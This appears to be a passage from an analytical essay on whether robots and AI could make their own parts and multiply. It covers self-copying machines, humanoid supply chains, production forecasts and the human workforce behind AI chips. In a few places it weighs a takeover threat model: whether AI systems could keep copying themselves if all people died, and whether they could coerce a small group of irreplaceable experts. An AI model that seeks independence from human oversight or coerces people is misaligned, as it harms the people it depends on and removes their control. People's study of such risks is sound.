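3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

A complete description of a self-copying machine would seem to need a description of itself, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this problem by having the machine use its tape twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways. But von Neumann assumed that the machine would find its parts ready-made, so he showed that self-copying is logically possible without explaining where a real machine would get parts such as motors.

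In 1980 a NASA summer study took up that problem with a design for a factory on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tons. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and build a second factory in about a year. The engineers realised that besides making every kind of part, the factory had to make enough of each in time. A factory that needs 1,000 bearings a year and can make only 500 will take two years to copy itself, even if every other part is ready in one.

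The NASA engineers thought that the factory, which the agency never built, could make most of its own mass, while Earth might go on supplying light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips. Writers on self-copying machines call these parts vitamins, because the body needs vitamins in tiny amounts and can't make most of them. If vitamins were 5 per cent of the mass, each new 100-ton factory would need only 5 tons from Earth. That would save a space agency a great deal, but each new factory would still depend on people on Earth to send the vitamins.

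Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005 to build a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. By 2008, one of the printers had made the plastic parts for another. An early version could make roughly half of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. Its owners bought the motors, circuit boards and metal rods, and assembled the machine themselves. Bowyer compared this to the relationship between flowers and insects, because the printer makes useful objects for people and they help it reproduce.

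Closure depends on what one counts. RepRap's score would be much lower if it included fasteners. Counting by mass would make a humanoid's closure look too high, because its chips weigh almost nothing but are among the hardest things to make.

### Where a humanoid's parts come from

Even if robots did all the assembly in Liuzhou, the plant would have very low closure, because most of a humanoid's parts come from elsewhere. UBTECH vice-president Pang Jianxin told Global Times that without China's supply chain, mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up all its cost advantages.

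| Part | What it does | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Move the joints | Often the robot maker, as at Unitree and 1X |
| Magnets | Let small motors produce strong turning forces | Mostly Chinese factories, with about nine-tenths of world output |
| Precision gears | Turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation | Specialists such as Harmonic Drive Systems in Japan and Leaderdrive in China |
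| Roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong straight push, for example in a leg | European specialists such as Rollvis, and a growing number of Chinese firms |
| Main computer chips | Run the robot policy | In NEO's case, Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC makes it |
| Battery cells | Store power | Mostly Chinese, South Korean and Japanese companies |

A company that makes its own motors does only the last stage of a long process. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, a rare earth metal. Miners dig up the ore, and chemical plants separate the neodymium from other rare earths that behave almost identically. Another factory melts it with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field, bakes it, cuts it to size and coats it against rust. A shortage of magnets weighing a few grams each can hold up a robot maker. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese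 export controls on magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus.

Gears and roller screws are difficult for a different reason. Their teeth or threads have to be accurate to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, which manufacturers achieve with special grinding machines, careful heat treatment and experienced staff. Epoch AI identified precision gears as the current limit on humanoid output. The companies that make the grinding machines also need motors, bearings and chips. To copy itself completely, a robot industry would have to make these machines as well as the robots.

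Some of the upstream work already needs few people. At 2,000 screws each, UBTECH's 10,000 robots would use 20 million screws a year, which one machine forming 100 a minute could make in about 3,300 hours. People would mainly be needed to change the tooling between the more than 50 kinds of screw, inspect samples and fix jams. In many battery and chip factories, too, machines do nearly all the processing and people keep the machines running. Robot makers could therefore find less labour upstream than they would expect from a list of suppliers, but the remaining work is varied and often skilled.

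Suppose each NEO takes 36 hours of labour at Hayward and, to use a made-up figure, another 300 hours at mines, parts factories and other suppliers. If robots took over everything at Hayward, labour per NEO would fall from 336 hours to 300. The same total workforce could then make only 12 per cent more robots, although 1X could truthfully say that its factory had no workers.

### If one per cent still needs people

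Suppose instead that machines take over nearly all the work throughout the supply chain. A workforce of 1,000 people who each work 1,800 hours a year supplies 1.8 million hours of labour. If each robot needs 100 hours of human labour from mine to finished product, that is enough for 18,000 robots a year. If machines take over 99 of those hours but people must still do the last one, the same workforce is enough for 1.8 million robots a year, or 100 times as many.

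If people supply *H* hours a year and each robot takes *h* of them to build, output can't exceed *H*/*h* robots a year. Automation lowers *h* and so raises the limit. How soon production reaches the new limit depends on how fast the machines multiply. The table assumes that their output doubles every year.

| Human work left per robot | Maximum output from the same workforce | Time to reach the maximum |
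|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 times today's | 3.3 years |
| 1 hour | 100 times today's | 6.6 years |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 times today's | 10 years |
| None | No limit from labour | – |

After 6.6 years in the one-hour case, adding machines no longer raises output without more human hours. If the workforce then grows by 1 per cent a year, so does output, which takes about 70 years to double instead of one. Each tenfold cut in human time per robot allows only another 3.3 years of rapid growth. To keep output doubling every year with the same workforce, engineers would have to halve the human time per robot every year.

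The hundredfold gain is also a best case, because it requires all 1,000 people to be able to do the remaining job. If that job is grinding precision gears and only ten of them know how, those ten can work a total of 18,000 hours a year. Output stays at 18,000 robots until the other 990 learn the trade.

But employers could hire more than 1,000 people by recruiting from industries where machines had replaced workers, and AI systems could direct the new recruits step by step. If each robot took one hour of human labour, 100,000 workers could make up to 180 million robots a year. It would therefore probably be a long time before a shortage of ordinary labour stopped growth, but a shortage of rarer skills could stop it much sooner.

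Substituting parts or materials can loosen the limit further. If rare-earth magnets run short, engineers can use weaker ones and accept a heavier motor. A maker can replace screws with clips, or a ground roller screw with a cheaper gear that wears out sooner. A redesign can also remove a job altogether, as when Figure eliminated the circuit board and moving cables from its robot's wrist.

Economists often describe easy substitution with a formula such as

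*Y* = *M*^0.99 × *H*^0.01

where *Y* is output, *M* is what machines contribute and *H* is what people contribute. If *M* doubles every year and *H* stays the same, output grows by about 98.6 per cent a year and never reaches a ceiling. In the earlier case, with the same 1 per cent but no substitution, growth eventually stops. The size of the human share therefore matters less in the long run than whether anything can take its place. The formula is too optimistic for some parts, though. A robot can do with a slower chip, but no quantity of extra steel makes up for having no chip at all. It also implies that output would fall to zero if people contributed nothing.

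For Cotra's question, 99 per cent closure would not be enough if the remaining 1 per cent had no substitute. Such an economy could grow a hundredfold and make its owners extremely rich, yet it would stop copying itself if everyone died. A stockpile of the missing parts would delay this, but a growing economy would use it up quickly. If people left behind enough of the essential parts for ten years at the current rate of production, and the machines kept doubling their output every year, the parts would run out in the fourth year.

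## How quickly robots could multiply

Robot makers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to the market researcher Counterpoint. Output has been doubling about every six months, but from a very small base. Epoch AI has studied how far production could rise while people still run the factories. Forethought has studied a different question, what would happen once machines could do all the work of making more machines, so the two answers aren't interchangeable.

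### Humanoids shipped so far

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint's. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports figures from IDC, another research firm. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), a Chinese industry alliance claims a higher number for Chinese makers alone.

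| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 3.7 times |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | nearly 4 times |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times |
| Chinese industry alliance | over 30,000 | – |

Those who count humanoids may define them differently, for example by including or excluding robots on wheels. The total for 2025 is also uncertain. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 robots from Chinese makers, about 80% of the world total, which implies roughly 18,000 worldwide.

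Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If they ship as many in the fourth quarter, the year's total will be about 54,000.

UBTECH accounts for much of the latest rise. ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) gives its share of third-quarter shipments as 19.8 per cent, which is about 3,200 robots. IDC had counted only about 900 from UBTECH in the whole first half. Compared with an average quarter in the first half, UBTECH's increase would be roughly 50 per cent of the world's, although the two firms may count differently. IT之家 links UBTECH's growth to a new range of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average for the first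 half.

Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places, and says that factories and warehouses are still mostly testing whether humanoids work there. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70 per cent of shipments, which is compatible with Counterpoint's account because a theme park is a commercial customer. Chinese companies made more than 95 per cent of the robots in IDC's count, and customers in China bought 77.9 per cent, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

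Market researchers expect growth to slow from its present pace. Smart Analytics Global forecasts production of 500,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and IDC forecasts 750,000, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). To reach those levels from 54,000 to 60,000 in 2026, production would have to double every 13 to 16 months.

### Tesla's line at Fremont

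Tesla's plans are far larger. In October 2026 the company began what Elon Musk called "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a line capable of making a million robots a year. Musk said reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer".

At a million humanoids a year, the line would make about 20,000 a week. In three weeks, it would make more than the world is likely to ship in 2026. If it began at 20 a week, it would have to double its output about every five weeks to reach that rate in a year.

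Tesla cleared space for its Optimus line in 46 days by removing the lines that had made its Model S and Model X cars, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Its engineers still have about 10,000 parts and production details to get right, and Chinese restrictions on rare-earth magnets remain a problem. Tesla described the first robots from the line as "production-quality" in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). But it has not revealed how many it has made, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026). The page also reports that Tesla is building a larger Optimus plant in Texas, and that its managers consider the hand the hardest part to develop.

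In December, Musk told shareholders that he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He has set high targets for Optimus before, and this one depends on suppliers as well as on Tesla. A million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave gears, compact gears used in the joints. QbitAI's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026) puts that at six times world output. Epoch AI estimates world output at about 12 million a year, in which case Tesla would need only a sixth more than the world makes. On either estimate, existing gear factories couldn't supply enough for a million robots a year.

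### If demand suddenly jumped

Epoch AI supposes that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand for them jumps and funding is not a constraint. It also supposes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. The date is only an example, since no robot can do most manual work yet. If demand jumps later, the results shift later too.

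The study first looks at how quickly manufacturers expanded when war created sudden demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 time | 4.65 times |
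| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 time | 1.7 times |

In the cases that Epoch AI considers most comparable, a jump in demand made the yearly growth factor of production 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. For humanoids, Epoch AI assumes that by the end of 2027 makers will produce 200,000 a year and output will be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. A jump in demand would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years at those rates, production would be 43 (3.5³) to 166 (5.5³) times as large, or about 9 to 33 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 30 million.

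These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Robots that could replace manual workers would be worth more than any product in the table, so companies might invest more. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch what they made, and even with government funding, synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing.

Epoch AI also checks what would run short. The first delay would be getting factories ready. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

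The second of those numbers looks low. At 1X's ratio of workers to robots, making 10 million robots a year would take over 200,000 people. Agility plans 500 staff for a plant meant to make 10,000 a year, and at that ratio the same output would take 500,000. Even that would be a small part of the world's factory workforce, and most of these jobs need little advanced training, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to hold production back for long.

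Parts are a bigger problem, and precision gears are the tightest limit. The humanoid in Epoch AI's calculation has six planetary gearboxes, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. Supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out at 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws at 1.5 million, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. These limits assume that robot makers get the entire world supply, which they won't. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not limit production.

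Gear makers can expand without the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Epoch AI thinks output could quadruple by 2030 without any jump in demand. With one, it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But Epoch AI assumes fairly simple hands. If hands as complex as Tesla's became standard, each robot could need three times as many gears, and the same supply would be enough for only about 1.7 to 5 million robots a year.

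The table gives Epoch AI's conclusions. A dash means that the study has no estimate of this kind.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible but harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
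| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |

The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because building factories would take up much of 2028. Humanoid production would exceed 15 million a year only if things went unusually well. For robot arms, Epoch AI suggests only that a jump in demand could cut the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months. At that pace, makers would produce roughly 3 to 8 million arms a year by the end of 2030.

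These numbers bear on the disagreement between Cotra and Lee about the roll-out. Suppose humanoid production grows at a steady rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 5 million a year at the end of 2030. Makers would build about 4.5 million robots in those three years, in line with the "millions" that Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need. If production then doubled every year, the total, ignoring robots that wear out, would pass 100 million about seven years after the jump in demand and a billion after about ten. Lee expects this stage to take 10 to 20 years, so Epoch AI's figures suggest the fast end of his range or something quicker. The figures don't affect the larger part of his forecast, which is the wait for a robot that can do the work.

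### Robots that need no human help

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the much stronger assumption that, after a stage in which AI directs human workers, machines will be able to do every physical task under the control of cheap AI. Factories then make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network of factories has doubled, without any single robot copying itself. The note estimates how long the first doubling would take with today's physical technology.

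One method is to work out how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which triples that, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI direction makes it twice as productive as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make:

Doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its yearly work = 100,000 / 240,000, or about five months

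(Their summary table prints this formula upside down, but the calculation uses it correctly.)

Five months is too short, because the robots would soon need new factories as well. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for wear on the factory. Say that charge is $20,000, and the factory lasts ten years. If robots and factories both have to double in *T* years, the robots must pay for the factory in *T* years instead of ten, and the charge grows to $20,000 × 10/*T*. The robots' earnings cover the cost when

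240,000*T* = 80,000 + 200,000/*T*

which gives a *T* of about 1.1 years. If the whole $100,000 were factory wear, *T* would be about two years.

Building faster also costs more. Companies usually take a year or two to build a factory, but to double everything in five months, the robots would have to build each one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think this extra cost mostly disappears at a doubling time of about two years, so they put the corrected figure at one to two years. They then suppose half the cost of making a robot today pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management. Cheap AI would remove that half and bring the doubling time back to about a year or less.

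The result depends heavily on the $240,000. A robot that produced only as much as one ordinary worker would earn $40,000 a year and take 2.5 years to pay for itself, even without new factories. This assumption isn't especially pessimistic, because the robot hand in the *TeleDex* experiment took about three times as long as a bare human hand, and a robot working day and night at a third of human speed would do one person's work.

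At that rate, whether robots can multiply depends on how long they last. A robot that wore out after two years would have earned $80,000, not enough to replace itself, and the population would shrink. A robot that lasted five years could pay for one copy after 2.5 years and another just as it wore out, and the population would double about every 3.6 years. Two and a half years of nonstop work is about 22,000 hours. Brooks's Sawyer robot lasted longer than that, but it had no legs or fingers. Figure 02 ran for 1,250 hours at BMW. Repairs and electricity would lengthen the payback time.

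### What factories can already produce

The other method, to which Davidson and Hadshar give more weight, starts from existing industry. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories and machines, it can double itself in a year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, but American manufacturing is about a thousand times that size. The ratio is the same either way.)

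Doubling time = value of the equipment / value added each year = 5.4 / 2.6, or about two years

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate. Wages are roughly half the cost of making new equipment, and robots would have to replace that labour, which lengthens the doubling time. They expect that running factories day and night would shorten it by more than that. Better management by AI might then shorten it by a further factor of two to four, so they conclude that the first doubling would take about a year or less.

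Both of those gains are open to doubt. Chip factories, steelworks and power stations already run day and night, so they would gain little from robots that don't sleep. The estimated gain from AI management is based on the same comparisons between good and average workers and firms as Forethought's estimate for AI-directed labour, so using both probably counts some of the gain twice.

A third problem is that factories need mines, power stations and construction firms, which have to double too. Power and mining usually need more equipment per dollar of value than manufacturing does. If 70 per cent of a new factory's value came from industries with a ratio of two years and 30 per cent from those with a ratio of five, the average would be 2.9 years.

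In its main text, Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take on the order of a year. In the appendix, it estimates "a few years", noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was strong. The longer estimate seems safer, because the one-year estimate depends on many favourable assumptions.

Robots that don't need people would double in number more slowly than humanoids made by people do now. Today's robot makers can use steel, chips, electricity and empty car plants that already exist, and even a million robots would use only a small part of them. Once robots make up a large share of all machinery, little spare capacity is left, so everything they depend on has to double as well. Epoch AI's growth rates therefore apply to the early years of a small industry, and Forethought's to a later stage in which machines do all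 the work. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double.

### How learning would speed up growth

Forethought expects growth to accelerate because products become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If robots and the machines around them became twice as easy to make, the same machines could produce twice as many copies in a year. The important number is how often total production has to double before the cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates from other industries:

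| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Electrical and other industries | 2–5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

The figures for chips and the whole economy use total research spending as the measure of production, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. One critic of the chip figure argues that manufacturers count chips instead, and that by this measure the cost falls by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling, so halving it takes two or three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar don't rely on chips and settle on one to five doublings for robots.

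The next table uses their model and assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Growth by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 | 2 years | 9 hours |

If the first doubling took three years instead, every time in the table would be three times as long.

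Humanoid prices give an early, very rough check. According to Yeniçağ, IDC reports that the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600 in a year, a drop of 20 per cent. If production before 2025 followed Epoch AI's trend, the total number of humanoids ever made grew a little over fourfold in that year, which is about two doublings. At that rate, the price would take six or seven doublings to halve, which is slower than anything in Forethought's range. But prices can move differently from production costs, and buyers may have switched between large and small models, so a few more years of data could change this estimate a good deal.

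The table also assumes that factories could learn as much in a few months as they used to learn in years. But some things take time to learn, such as which joints fail after 10,000 hours of use. Some readers of the note made the opposite criticism, that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each doubling than human engineers do. Both criticisms may be right, since AI could improve designs much faster than people can and still have to wait for wear tests.

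### Why Forethought stops at days or weeks

The model sets no limit on how fast robots can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots if 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching it powered robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. That is about a billion times the number of humanoids people had built when the note appeared. If the first doubling took a year, then by the time there were that many robots, learning would have cut the doubling time to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the fastest. No factory can double in a second, so learning must stop shortening the doubling time at some point.

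They therefore take a limit from biology. Leaving bacteria aside as too simple, they point to fruit flies, which have brains and can double in days, and to rats, which take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on speed. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

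Animals are poor evidence for a limit on how quickly robots could multiply. Evolution didn't design rats to multiply as fast as physics allows, so a good engineer might do better. But rats also have advantages that an industry lacks. They eat food that other organisms have made, and they only have to produce more rats, while a robot industry would have to copy mines, chip factories and power stations too. Although rats show that something complicated can double in six weeks, they don't show that a whole economy could do the same.

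### What could keep growth slower

Energy is the clearest limit on the early doublings. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them. An industry that ran only on solar power and used all of it to make new panels would need about a year to double its energy supply. If it used half for panels and half for everything else, it would need about two years. Defenders of fast growth reply that this limit applies only to present technology, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double in days, and fusion might replace solar power. Their reply is reasonable for the distant future, but nobody can yet build solar panels that multiply as fast as duckweed. The first robot factories could delay the problem by using existing power stations.

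Raw materials may limit the growth of robots less than they seem to. A billion 70-kilogram humanoids would weigh 70 million tonnes, less than 4 per cent of the world's annual steel output. However, the factories and mines behind them would weigh far more, and some materials are much scarcer than steel. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mines. They add that the human body is made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so a capable machine doesn't have to contain rare ones. But an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, so miners and engineers have much longer to respond than they would if a robot economy doubled every year.

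Robots may also be unable to speed up some inputs and steps. Suppose a factory takes 12 months to build, including two months for concrete to harden and equipment to be tested. If robots do the rest ten times as fast, the factory takes three months. Even if they did the rest instantly, it would still take two. Engineers can sometimes remove the slow step, perhaps by using steel in place of concrete, but then the next slowest step limits how quickly the factory can be built. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a poor learning curve could similarly hold back all the others. Any job that still needed people would have the same effect, as with the last hour of human work in each robot.

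Lastly, growth depends on demand for the robots. The payback calculation values a robot's work at today's wages, but wages would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Robots would also become cheaper to make, since wages are part of their cost, so lower wages wouldn't necessarily lengthen the doubling time. A lack of buyers would lengthen it, which is why FANUC's robot-built robots never led to rapid growth in their numbers.

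Forethought replies that the incentives would be enormous, since cheap physical labour could end hunger, make everyone rich and give a country a decisive military advantage. Rival governments might then build machines whether or not consumers wanted them. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would be better at this. But for every doubling time, the note assumes that the machines are used only to make more machines. If their owners used four-fifths of the output for houses, food and weapons, an industry that could double in one year would take five.

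## How many people the AI supply chain still needs

People still run the mines, chip factories and power stations that would have to expand as the number of robots grows. Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people supporting today's AI systems is a guess. In a discussion with Lee, she called for someone to map the whole supply chain, record what people and machines do at each stage, and track how many people could suddenly die without affecting the AI systems.

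### A partial map

The most reliable workforce figures are for chip making. TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has 44,027, according to Stock Analysis's share-data page *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*. Together they employ about 135,000 people, or 1.3 per cent of 10 million, the low end of Cotra's guess, so if she is right, nearly everyone AI depends on works outside these two companies.

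In the table, a dash marks a gap in the map. It doesn't mean that a stage has no workers or no automation.

| Stage | Workforce | What machines do | What people still do | Automation under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, including quartz | – | Crushing and sorting, and haulage at some large mines | Blasting, repairs, moving equipment | Driverless trucks |
| Silicon wafers | – | Growing, slicing and polishing crystals | Setting up and repairing machines | – |
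| Chip factories | 90,557 at TSMC, in all jobs | Carrying wafers, scheduling, much of the inspection | Installing and repairing machines, tracing faults | "Autonomous" factories planned for 2030 |
| Chip-making equipment | 44,027 at ASML, in all jobs | – | Assembly, installation, servicing | – |
| Power stations and grid | – | Much of the moment-to-moment control | Construction, inspection, repairing lines | Robots that place solar panels |
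| Data-centre construction | – | A few repetitive jobs | Wiring, pipework, welding | Floor-drilling robots |
| Data-centre upkeep | About six engineers at one site | Detecting faults and routing work around them | Replacing broken parts | Robots that handle optical cables |

Governments and companies publish employment figures for mining, electricity and construction, so someone could fill many of these gaps. It is harder to decide whom to count. If a power station with 200 staff sends 5 per cent of its electricity to data centres, AI's share of the staff is ten people. But ten people can't run the station, so AI depends on most of the 200. However, if AI systems had no human customers to share the grid with, most power stations could close, and AI would need far fewer people than the electricity industry employs. Chip factories raise the same problem. TSMC made 12,682 different products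 for 534 customers in 2025, including chips for cars, phones and televisions.

Collier, the moderator, pointed out that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Chip engineers have to eat, so AI also depends on farmers. Suppose every worker in the supply chain relies on three other people for food, housing, schooling and health care. Then 10 million people would include only 2.5 million who work in the supply chain itself. Each time a robot replaced one of those workers, AI would also stop depending on the three people who supported that worker. Cotra doesn't say whether her guess includes these supporting people.

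### Inside a chip factory

Machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories. At TSMC, an automated system carries wafers between machines, AI software schedules them, and other software looks for defects and failing equipment.

Technicians' jobs at TSMC's Arizona site illustrate the work that still needs people. World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* describes facilities technicians who maintain the pipes, wiring and chemical lines, equipment technicians who repair the chip-making machines, and process technicians who monitor the chemicals and gases. The site has more than 3,000 employees and expects nearly 6,000 once three factories are fully running, or just under 2,000 per factory. Lee suspects that most routine tasks have already been automated, and that factories keep people on the night shift largely because machines sometimes break.

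The most ambitious plans for these factories come from South Korea. SK hynix, which makes the fast memory chips that sit beside GPUs, wants an autonomous factory by 2030. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) describes three parts of the plan:

- AI software learns from engineers' past judgements and helps them decide what to do. The company says this has already cut the time for jobs such as maintenance and defect analysis by more than half.
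- Robots with cameras and self-driving carts move materials, and the overhead hoists that carry wafers become smarter. The company expects to keep about 30 per cent fewer spare parts in stock.
- A digital twin, a detailed simulation of the factory, lets engineers test a new layout or train the AI without stopping production.

Samsung (2026) intends to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, from incoming materials to final shipment. It will introduce humanoid robots in phases, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026). Samsung is also working with NVIDIA on a system of more than 50,000 GPUs for its chip factories (fabs), partly to predict when equipment needs maintenance. NVIDIA (2025) also supplies the software for SK hynix's digital twin, which NVIDIA calls progress towards "robotic self-optimizing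 fabs".

These plans are good evidence that chip makers want more automation, but a factory that is autonomous in this sense can still employ many people. SK hynix's biggest reported saving comes from helping engineers decide faster. When a pump is wearing out, the software may predict the failure and order a replacement, but someone still has to open the machine and install the new one.

TSMC's workforce is growing despite its automation. In 2025 its revenue rose by 32 per cent and its staff by 8 per cent, so revenue per employee rose by about 22 per cent, although some of that increase came from selling more valuable chips. Anyone tracking Cotra's number would need to distinguish the total number of people from the number per chip, because the total can rise for years while the number per chip falls.

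### Jobs and irreplaceable people

TSMC could replace most of its employees with new recruits. Its 90,557 employees consist of 24,917 technicians, 11,368 assistant engineers and clerical staff, 44,690 professionals and 9,582 managers. According to World Journal, a course for new manufacturing workers in Arizona takes 11 weeks, and apprenticeships for equipment and process technicians take 18 to 24 months. If all the technicians left and everyone else stayed, TSMC might replace most of the technicians within a few years, provided it had enough people to train the recruits. Replacing the engineers would be harder.

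Suppose TSMC's factories depend on 10,000 pieces of know-how that nobody has written down, such as how to stop one particular machine from scratching wafers, and five employees know each piece. If the company could choose who stayed, it would need only one person for each piece, or at most 10,000 people, about a ninth of its workforce. They couldn't run the factories by themselves, but they could teach recruits to do the rest of the work.

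If people disappeared at random, the company would lose a piece of know-how only when all five people who knew it were gone.

| Staff who disappear at random | Pieces of know-how lost, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3% | almost certainly none |
| 50% | about 310 |
| 90% | about 5,900 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

The first row is close to an ordinary year. TSMC hired over 9,200 people in 2025 and grew by 6,732, so roughly 2,500 people, or 3 per cent of its staff, must have left. They probably left a few at a time and could hand over their work first, so we can't infer from normal turnover how the company would cope with suddenly losing half its staff.

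The model also separates AI's need for experts from its need for manual workers. If an AI system learned all 10,000 pieces, TSMC would have no irreplaceable experts, but it would still need thousands of people to make repairs until robots could do so. The number of irreplaceable people matters more for Cotra's worry about AI coercing a small group.

### Whether AI could learn the unwritten part

The last row of the table is Lee's thought experiment, in which the chip industry keeps its machines and textbooks but loses all its workers. Restarting it might take decades. Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

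Such details matter because making a chip takes so many steps that a newcomer could run every machine nearly correctly and still produce mostly scrap. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, and one failed step ruins the chip. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the chips work. At 99.9 per cent per step, only 37 per cent do, and at 99 per cent, almost none do.

AI Impacts adds that other organisations have found this local expertise hard to copy. TSMC's training rule helps explain why: 70 per cent of learning should come from experience, 20 per cent from feedback and guidance, and only 10 per cent from formal teaching.

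But the companies' own files contain a lot of what the textbooks leave out. TSMC's employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, more than seven for every current employee. Some are surely minor or out of date, but presumably someone wrote down at least an outline of each. Lee mentions only machines and textbooks in the thought experiment. If the survivors also had these records and the settings stored in the machines, decades seems too long for people with good technical training, though they would still have to learn whatever nobody recorded.

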